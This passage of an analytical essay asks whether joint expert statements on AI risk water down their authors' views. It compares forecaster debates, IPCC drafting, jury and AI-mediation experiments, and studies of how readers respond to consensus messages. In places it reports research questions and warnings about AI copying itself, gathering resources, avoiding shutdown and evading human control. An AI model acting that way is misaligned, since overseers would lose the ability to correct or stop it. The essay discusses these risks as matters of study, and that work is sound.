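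One explanation was that the participants hadn't engaged with the arguments properly. So in April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks they read, forecast, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

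| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate moved a little, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public, not to the other group's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding did not explain their disagreement.

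The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the disagreement came from more basic assumptions. The skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happens to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives.

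The last row of the table matters most for drafting. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 when the deadline was 2100 and the definition of catastrophe was strict. They differed by a third when the period was a thousand years and other severe outcomes counted, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. A convener can therefore remove nearly all of the disagreement, without changing anyone's mind, by leaving out the date, as the extinction sentence does, and broadening the definition of harm.

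Experts can also agree more easily on what to do than on the odds. One skeptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" of being far too high. The median skeptic's estimate was well below 1 per cent, so the group may not have shared this view. But both camps wanted to see dangerous-capability tests, and they could have signed a call for them far more easily than a shared estimate.

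### Agreement within days

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agree on a text in a few days. If eight weeks of serious debate hardly changed 22 people's minds, the scientists at Ditchley Park or Venice are unlikely to have changed one another's views on the size of the risk in that time. More probably they agreed beforehand, or found wording that didn't require them to resolve their differences. The conveners chose whom to invite, whereas the debate's organisers had deliberately looked for people who disagreed.

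The comparison is limited because it involves only twenty-two people, and nobody asked them to write anything together. A group with a publication deadline has a reason to compromise that forecasters lack. Workshops also mostly discuss proposals, and people may be more flexible about those than about the probability of an existential catastrophe.

The study did find one way joint texts might change minds. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence. A researcher who wasn't at the meeting could take a statement signed by a hundred respected colleagues the same way, but will learn less from it if its wording is weaker than what the signers believe.

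*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The Institute's panel has since provided a longer test of how far opinions move. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice answered the question about AI's effect by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74 per cent of participants ended within a point of where they had started, despite nine months of new AI models. The question was about the size of AI's impact, not its danger.

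### Two signatories in their own words

Yoshua Bengio has spoken more strongly on his own than in the report he chaired, mostly because he was asked for different things. Governments had asked for a summary of the evidence, and the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, makes no policy recommendations. The next month, Canada's House of Commons asked for his opinion. He told it that it was "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could be used against people or evade human control, and that such models were on the horizon. He has also called the present course Russian roulette with humanity, as the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. There is no sign in the report or the testimony that another contributor made him take out a demand.

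Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". The paper on an intelligence explosion, which he and 21 co-authors published that month, leaves this figure out. His co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft might well have refused to sign a paper that included it. A better reason to omit it is that, as Hinton added, nobody knows how to estimate the risk. A scientist can sensibly offer a guess in an interview without putting it in a paper with references.

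Other researchers gave higher estimates that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These figures can't replace a survey, because they differ in their time frames and conditions and come from people whose views made news.

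Public remarks may also be softer than private ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose phrases for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. He was arguing a case and named nobody. If he is right, an executive's interview is a poor baseline for judging a joint text, because the executive has already toned down their views for the press.

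People who write alone can be vague too. That month the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His warning gives no probability or date, even though he didn't need a committee to agree on the wording.

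## Evidence from climate assessments

Surveys show what AI researchers think, but not how a joint statement changed during drafting, and conveners rarely publish their drafts. The drafting of climate assessments is much better documented. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and sociologists, historians and its own authors have since studied how it writes its reports. An assessment involves 782 authors, 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*. The IPCC publishes the comments, including a warning that the abbreviations FOLU and AFOLU in its 2014 mitigation summary sound confusingly alike. Its early projections are also old enough to compare with later observations.

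### Scientists first, then governments

The IPCC reaches agreement in two stages. In the first, scientists write the chapters. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on a lead author's experience, describes teams of 12 to 15 people who take each chapter through three drafts, with outside comments between them. Under an older version of the IPCC's procedures, reprinted by the National Academies, lead authors should "clearly identify disparate views" that have significant support. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, finds that observers and participants still differ over whether an IPCC consensus represents the points all the authors accept or their serious disagreements.

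In the second stage, governments approve a short summary for policymakers. They first send written comments on a draft, which the authors revise. Delegates then meet the authors for several days and go through the summary line by line until no government objects. The authors have some protection, because the summary must be consistent with the chapters and only the scientists leading the session can introduce changes. IPCC rules allow formal minority reports, but Hulme notes that participants rarely use them.

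Governments do not edit the chapters line by line, and according to *Chapter 5 and the Summary for Policy Makers* (2014), researchers alone write a longer technical summary. If a finding is in the technical summary but not in the summary for policymakers, the governments' approval session is the likely reason. If it is missing from the chapters too, the scientists or the evidence probably explain its absence.

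### The ice missing from the table

The best-known complaint about the scientists' stage concerns sea level. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment, published in 2007, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. The range left out the possibility that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The available models could not reproduce what scientists were already seeing. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up.

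*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes at least four options open to the assessment's writers. They could have used the existing models with warnings attached, collected rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. Instead, they left out future acceleration and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

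In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that groups seeking consensus often set aside poorly understood processes in this way. New observations had shown that scientists understood the ice less well than they had thought, yet the published range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report and had a lower maximum.

Susan Solomon, a co-chair of the 2007 report, and several of its authors called this criticism misleading in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed out that the summary did mention the risk from the ice in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers remember the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around them. The climate scientist interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* gave the example of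 the writer Bjørn Lomborg, who was citing the IPCC's range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal.

It is less clear that the need for agreement caused the omission. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) examines the decision through documents and interviews. None of the people interviewed about it mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to the extracts in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). The scientists who wrote the 2007 report agreed that new data were the main reason they could no longer give a figure. O'Reilly et al. think that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the problem worse.

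Other IPCC teams faced similar disagreements and still published numbers. For example, the team that assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed the whole spread of plausible results. The consensus procedure therefore did not force the sea-level authors to omit the ice. Several of them told interviewers they had made the best judgment they could with the information available. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres, but too late for the IPCC's deadline. A careful author working alone in 2006 might also have left the number out, though perhaps without making the remaining range look complete.

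A survey gives somewhat better evidence that individual experts' views differ from the group's. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) discusses a study that asked 90 specialists for their own projections. They typically thought that, with high emissions, sea level was likely to rise 0.7 to 1.2 metres by 2100, while the IPCC's range that year was about 0.5 to 1 metre. The ranges overlap a good deal, and the specialists who replied may have been more worried than those who did not.

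### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level decision was part of a wider habit, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. If so, most of their mistakes should be underestimates. The table shows some comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements, which Brysse and colleagues collected from earlier studies.

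| Projection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise, 2001 report: less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Warming, 2001 report | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Within the range |
| Warming, 1990 report | Less warming than projected | Too high |
| Summer sea ice in the Arctic, 2007 report | Less ice than in the worst case | Loss too low |

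The IPCC had also left the carbon that thawing ground will release out of all its projections, although the effect could be large. Frozen ground holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. The IPCC was slightly bolder than other experts about hurricanes, though. Its 2007 report called an increase in intense storms "likely", while ten specialists with a wide range of views later said only that a substantial increase in the most intense storms was more likely than not.

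These comparisons cast doubt on the accusation that the IPCC routinely exaggerates. They are weaker evidence of a general bias towards caution, because they cover only a few quantities over short periods, and several of the studies used the same data. Some projections were also accurate. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers* (dana1981, 2012), a post on a website that rebuts climate sceptics, lists Frame and Stone's paper among several that support the IPCC's warming projections.

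The most direct evidence of softening comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, thought both had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Both men linked this to a fear of losing credibility or being attacked.

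Scientists had reason to fear being accused of alarmism. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

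Fear of ridicule also affects people who write alone. James Hansen, then a NASA climate scientist, complained of "scientific reticence" in individual papers as well as in IPCC reports. Hansen (2007) accepted that caution has merits but thought it dangerous where delay could lock in a disaster. If every author would have toned down a claim anyway, the need for agreement did not dilute it. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the habit is stronger in groups, but their main evidence is the ice-sheet decision. Oppenheimer co-wrote *The Limits of Consensus* and the papers by O'Reilly and Brysse, so those three are not independent assessments of the decision. Hulme notes that Hansen separately argued that the IPCC's sea-level projections were too conservative.

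### A range that kept its numbers

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a panel of American scientists estimated it at 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The IPCC adopted the resulting range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990 and repeated it in its next two assessments, although climate models changed considerably over that period.

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues asked how the range had stayed the same while the science changed. They found that scientists had kept changing what the range meant. It could describe the spread of results from different models, for example, or an expert's judgment about the true value. They called the range an "anchoring device" because it connected modellers, researchers studying the effects of warming, and policymakers, who each used it in their own way. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes their study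 as showing a particularly stable example of what Star and Griesemer called a boundary object. The study also shows that drafters can be ambiguous with figures as well as with words such as "human control".

The IPCC raised the bottom of its climate sensitivity range to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. By then it gave a probability of at least two-thirds that the true value lay within the range, whereas the 1979 panel had given no probability. The 2013 report also gave no single best estimate, explaining in a footnote that different lines of evidence did not agree.

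A repeated number can be too strong as well as too weak, so this kind of stability is not the same as dilution. But it fits the prediction that old wording is hard to remove when a group needs agreement to change it. Anyone who wanted to change the range, rather than repeat it, had to persuade colleagues that the evidence had changed. The IPCC did eventually narrow the likely range, to between 2.5 and 4 °C in 2021, after several lines of evidence had converged.

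### What governments do to a summary

Summaries do not usually get shorter at the governments' stage, although it has a worse reputation than the scientists' stage. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts sent to governments with the final versions of eight summaries from 2007 to 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent.

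Mach and colleagues classified every revision to one of them, the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change. Of the 886 revisions, the summary's authors made 598 before the delegates met. Most of these early changes made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Changes made during the meeting were more often meant to add examples or make the text more relevant to policy. These purposes suggest that many delegates wanted their own concerns covered, although trading between delegates can also lengthen a text.

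Mach and colleagues assigned each revision up to two purposes. Changing the degree of qualification, which includes how heavily a claim is hedged, made up only about 5 per cent of the purposes for the authors' revisions and 6 per cent of those for revisions in the meeting. The figure for the meeting should have been much higher if governments had spent the week demanding "may" in place of "will". However, one well-placed change of verb can matter more than 50 clarifications, and delegates can also weaken a claim by changing its emphasis or surrounding it with other material.

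The classification also has a weakness, because the four researchers relied on their own knowledge of why each change was made. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that he has called the approval process "a little jewel". Someone less fond of the process might have seen political softening where the researchers saw policy relevance, though the word counts do not depend on such judgments.

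Even politically sensitive passages usually grew. In the 2013 summary on climate science, the text on the recent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128, and the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 to 275. The cumulative emissions passage supports the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can emit if warming is to stay below a given level.

China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. Critics said that one graph ignored gases other than carbon dioxide. The authors had expected trouble because of earlier comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter carefully. Governments that disliked the finding could delay it and add to it, but they did not remove it.

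### What Berlin removed

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on reducing emissions. They removed three figures and ten panels that grouped countries by region or income. The income figures used four groups, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Governments also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233.

The grouping mattered because countries were negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement. The United Nations climate convention broadly divides countries into developed and developing, whereas sorting them by income draws attention to middle-income countries whose emissions were growing fast. Shreekant Gupta, one of the report's coordinating lead authors, cites newspaper reports of the reasons for the objections. He writes in *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* that developing countries saw the graphs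 as an opening for industrialised countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change.

Saudi Arabia presented its objection to the income groups as methodological. Third World Network quotes the Saudi delegate as saying that the IPCC normally uses five regions or a division between developed and developing countries. The IPCC's record lists 13 delegations that had reservations about the income groups, including India, Egypt, Bolivia and the Maldives. These delegations could block the figures in the summary for policymakers but not in the technical summary. Saudi Arabia therefore asked that presentations of the technical summary mention their reservations.

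Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, helped lead the chapter on international cooperation. A few days after the meeting, he published an open letter complaining that one or two countries had been able to remove sentences and examples. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces the letter. Stavins described the result as "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them" (National Geographic, 2014). Many of the delegates were also negotiators in the climate talks that the chapter assessed.

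Stavins was a participant with a chapter to defend. He wrote that some 195 country delegations took part, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) counted representatives of 107 governments. The word counts support his main point, and so does *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) from PIK, the research institute of one of the three co-chairs. It states that governments could not agree on parts of the summary and that the material was cut as a result.

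Berlin is a much clearer case of dilution than the missing ice. The authors had put the figures in their draft, and no new evidence appeared during the week. The researchers also kept the material in the full report, which provides a public baseline for comparison.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the climate assessment, thought that blaming government interference was too simple. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), they argue that shielding scientists from governments would probably make the summaries less relevant to policy. The way a graph groups countries can affect how readers think about responsibility, even when every number in it is correct. This is a good reason to show the data in more than one way, but it doesn't justify removing the graphs.

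How the chair runs a session may also affect the outcome. Governments approved a box on dangerous climate change in one 2014 summary, and it grew by a third, but later that year they deleted a similar box from another. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the variation between sessions to how the scientists in charge handled them.

### Reporting the extreme without agreeing on it

The IPCC eventually found a better way to report the risk from ice sheets. In the 2021 summary on climate science for its Sixth Assessment, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out" because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. The summary's graph shows this "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome as a dashed line alongside the likely projections, where people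 looking for a number are likely to see it.

The authors only had to agree that nobody could exclude a two-metre rise, not on how probable it was, and governments approved the wording line by line. So a report can warn about extreme outcomes even when it requires author consensus and is subject to a government veto. But getting from the 2007 table to the 2021 graph took 14 years, and better research on ice sheets helped.

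Van der Sluijs and co-authors (2010) argue that seeking consensus gives too little exposure to both scientific and political dissent. Hulme describes proposals for expert votes, minority reports and surveys that collect each specialist's estimate separately. He also gives the argument for consensus, that a shared conclusion shows the public that experts have reconciled their differences by reasoning from the same evidence. Reporting a range with a labelled extreme partly addresses both arguments, but it works best for quantities such as sea level, which everyone measures in the same units.

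### How far the comparison reaches

The scientists' stage of the IPCC process is the most like writing an AI assessment report, because in both a team summarises studies, not all of them its own, and experts comment on the drafts. The *International AI Safety Report* could face the sea-level authors' problem whenever it has to put a number on a danger that existing tests measure badly. Leaving out the number may be honest, but readers can then mistake the remaining figures for the whole risk. The report could instead follow the 2021 example by printing a severe outcome beside the expected one and stating plainly how little is known about the severe one.

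The Berlin deletions are much less relevant to the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report, because governments do not approve either one line by line. The IPCC's lost figures are therefore not evidence that governments have removed similar material from those two reports. The lack of line-by-line approval also makes the AI reports easier for a minister to dismiss than a climate summary whose every sentence the minister's delegation approved.

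Climate assessments' bias towards less dramatic claims may not carry over to joint statements on AI risk. Climate scientists mostly feared accusations of alarmism. AI researchers face those too, but the conveners of several well-known AI statements started with a dramatic claim, about extinction or loss of control, and then looked for people who would sign. AI assessment reports, whose writers include sceptics, are more likely to show the same bias as climate assessments.

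AI research also has a shorter history than climate science and changes faster. The IPCC had the bad luck that new observations undermined its sea-level models while it was writing, but this is close to normal in AI. In 2026, the best model had almost reached experts' median forecast for December before their survey closed. An AI report that looks timid on publication may therefore only be a few months out of date. Short forecasts do make dilution easier to study. Researchers waited years to check the IPCC's sea-level projections, but they can check a claim about what AI agents will do next year while its drafters still remember why they chose the wording.

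## Experiments on group drafting and on readers

Experimenters can test how a drafting rule affects what people write by giving similar groups different rules and comparing the results. Records of past drafting can't show what the same people would have written under a different rule. Experimenters can also give similar readers different messages and compare their responses. The closest experiments mostly used members of the public rather than scientists. Some tested how a rule affects a group's decision, and others tested how agreement or dissent among experts affects an audience.

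### Juries and coloured balls

In 1998 the theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that people with a veto may suppress their doubts rather than act on them. Their example was a jury that can convict only if every member votes to do so. A juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free. In that case the others have probably seen signs of guilt, so a juror who has seen a sign of innocence has reason to discount it. With enough jurors reasoning like this, the jury will convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule.

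Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars they had been given. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, the other held the reverse, and each person privately saw one ball from the group's jar. Under unanimity, many people voted to "convict" even when their own ball pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The researchers could explain both results with a model in which people sometimes vote by mistake.

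A rough calculation shows why mistakes matter so much. In it, convicting a defendant stands for including a claim in a joint text, and convicting an innocent defendant stands for including a false claim. Six people each have a clue that is right 70 per cent of the time.

| How the six people vote | Votes needed | False claims included | True claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own clue | 4 | 7% | 26% |
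| Each follows their own clue | 6 | Under 0.1% | 88% |
| As the theory predicts | 6 | 19% | 48% |
| Each follows their own clue, with mistakes | 4 | 11% | 33% |
| Partly as the theory predicts, with mistakes | 6 | 6% | 77% |

In the third row, people whose clue counts against a claim still accept it 65 per cent of the time. In the last row they accept it half the time, and people with a favourable clue reject the claim by mistake one time in ten. In the fourth row, people make mistakes at the same rate in both directions. Under unanimity, one mistaken rejection keeps a claim out, so mistakes make the rule let in fewer false claims but also leave out most of the true ones.

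The order of voting may matter too. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired experiments in which jurors who voted one after another behaved significantly differently from jurors who voted all at once, although in theory the two groups should behave alike. A convener who collects written comments separately might therefore end up with a different text from one who asks each person in turn around a table.

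Everyone in these laboratory juries had the same reason to want the right answer, whereas a company's scientist in a drafting group may also want to protect the company. The juries could also only say yes or no, so they couldn't keep a claim by rewording it, as a drafting group can.

### A machine that writes the draft

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave small groups of British residents joint statements to revise, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They built an AI system at Google DeepMind to write the statements and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

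Groups usually had five members, who each began by privately writing a short paragraph of opinion. One language model then generated many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system ran a simulated election on these predictions to choose which statements to show the group. The members ranked those statements and criticized the winner in writing. The system used their criticisms to produce new statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two rounds. This process is fairly close to the rounds of comments behind a research agenda, except that nobody had a veto or had to sign anything.

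Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for writing the statement their group liked most. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The lead is modest, and the mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

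The results on criticism are more useful to conveners. In three large sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Participants might simply have liked a text they had worked on, so in a further test everyone wrote criticisms but the system sometimes ignored them. The groups ranked the statements higher when the system had used their criticisms.

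Minority views had more influence than they would have had under a simple majority vote. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. People who dislike a draft probably have more to say about it, so a round of comments can favour objectors even when they can't block anything, though a veto would have had a far larger effect.

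Meanwhile, the participants' own views shifted the other way. In groups that started out divided, the majority grew in about 30 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A text revised through comments could therefore concede more to objectors than its authors' final opinions would justify.

Some participants were also persuaded. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The system seems to have changed more minds than the eight-week debate on AI risk, which changed hardly any, but this may not carry over to meetings where specialists draft a statement on AI risk. A representative sample of 200 people who used the system did not change their views on Brexit at all, and specialists who have argued about AI risk for years are probably more like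 voters on Brexit than like people asked about the voting age.

It is harder to say whether these groups diluted their texts. In two-thirds of cases, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph, which counts against dilution. They reported no change of view in 60 per cent of cases, so in at least a quarter of cases someone preferred the group's wording without having changed their mind. But they may simply have preferred a polished statement of about 125 words to the 65 or so they had written in five minutes. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but both were group texts and could have been vaguer than what individuals wrote.

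### Criticism since 2025

There are no known independent replications of the 2024 result. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well AI mediation systems perform.

Tessler and colleagues thought their method could in theory serve groups of hundreds. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In its test, language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The models did not revise their summaries after criticism, so the criticism round may have been what protected minorities in the earlier study. A convener who used a model to condense comments from a hundred contributors, without letting them check the result, could lose the unusual objections first.

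*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises another criticism, Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. This is also a practical concern for joint texts, because a system that selects whatever wording most people will approve could easily select strategically ambiguous wording, and high approval ratings would not reveal the ambiguity.

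Dissenters may also need more help than a comment form provides. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups where some members had more power than others. Counterarguments written by an AI system made the discussion more balanced and the participants more satisfied. When the system relayed the minority's own messages, minority members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. So a junior researcher might not welcome a chance to object through an intermediary.

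### Showing readers that experts disagree

Conveners care about dissent partly because of how readers will react to it. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientific disagreement they heard about. Even a small sceptical minority of scientists reduced support for dealing with an environmental problem, regardless of respondents' social and economic background. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate.

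Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume near-total agreement until someone tells them otherwise. That does not fit climate change very well. In a later experiment in 27 countries, people who had not yet seen any message guessed that about 85 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, when the true figure is at least 97 per cent. Perhaps people assume agreement on an unfamiliar problem but not on one they have heard politicians argue about. If so, as AI risk becomes a political issue, a statement that doesn't mention disagreement will reassure readers less than it once did.

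### Telling readers that experts agree

That later experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), is the largest of the reader experiments, with 10,527 participants. A third read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read both this and that 88 per cent agree climate change is a crisis. The rest read an unrelated message.

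The table gives the effects of the 97 per cent message in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of the message's readers who would score above the average for people who had not seen it, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the share would be 50 per cent.

| Outcome | Effect | Share above the other group's average |
|---|---|---|
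| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People learned what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed only slightly and their support for action hardly changed. The 95 per cent interval for policy support runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so a small benefit is possible. Two earlier meta-analyses also found a large effect on perceived agreement and small effects on beliefs and worry, and one of them found that messages of this general type had no effect on support for public action. Some American studies, however, found an effect on policy support. The participants in the 27 countries were recruited mostly through social media and were better educated than average, which may have limited how much the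 message could change their minds.

Adding the 88 per cent figure made people more confident about how far scientists agree, but not more worried or more supportive of action. They had already guessed about 84 per cent, so they learned little from the figure. The researchers also suggest that 88 per cent may be too low to persuade, because readers notice the other 12 per cent.

Messages about scientific agreement can increase support for an action when it follows more directly from the belief. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, average support was 6.21 among the 163 people who saw such a message and 5.66 among the 43 who did not. The comparison group is very small. Still, learning that vaccines are safe gives someone an obvious reason to support vaccination, while a person who learns that people are warming the climate may still oppose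 a tax on petrol.

The most closely related experiments on AI tested a hopeful message. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which statements about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research. The statements raised people's estimates of agreement, and higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. This indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference in support between people who saw the statements and people who did not. No comparable experiment on agreement about AI *risk* has been found.

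The Harvard event on AI risk is closer in subject but had no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 96 per cent of those who answered both surveys agreed at least somewhat, after the event, that AI risk should be a global priority. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The audience had heard the arguments at length, while most readers of a joint statement will see only a headline and some names.

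Readers may also have less trust in the people who sign statements on AI. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys of thousands of Americans that showed lower trust in AI scientists than in climate scientists or scientists in general. But low trust doesn't necessarily make a message useless. In the 27-country test, people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, because their first guesses were further off.

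### The temptation to hide dissent

Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment gives conveners a reason to leave out dissent notes, but only if readers never learn about the dissent from anyone else. Critics of AI risk such as Andrew Ng publish their objections, and journalists quote them. Nobody in the experiment found out later that a report had concealed a disagreement, so it can't show how much harm that would do. The participants were also members of the public, while assessment reports are for ministers and officials, who need to know which findings are contested even if this makes them less enthusiastic.

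If the aim is public support for a policy, making the wording vaguer to gain more signatories also seems a poor choice. The extra names may convince readers that experts agree, which is the belief that consensus messages change most, without making them want governments to act. Climate communicators at least had 97 per cent agreement on a definite claim. Based on the curve fitted to the AI Impacts survey, the strongest claim that 97 per cent of AI researchers would accept is that the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 0.5 per cent.

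None of this shows that a specific text with few names would be more effective. The main climate message stated a fact and contained no request, which may be why it had so little effect on support for action. A message that scientists agree on a particular law might have a larger effect. Joint texts can also work without changing public opinion, for example by making it easier for a company's employees to raise concerns at work.

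### An experiment with real drafters

None of these experiments used groups of senior scientists from rival institutions, and no participant's career depended on the wording. Language models can't easily stand in for such people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of AI agents the starting answers that members of 100 human groups had given to a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. About a fifth of the human participants never posted anything, and the human rate of agreement ranged from 24 to 57 per cent depending on how Shao scored it. Researchers who study drafting also have to decide whether silence counts as consent.

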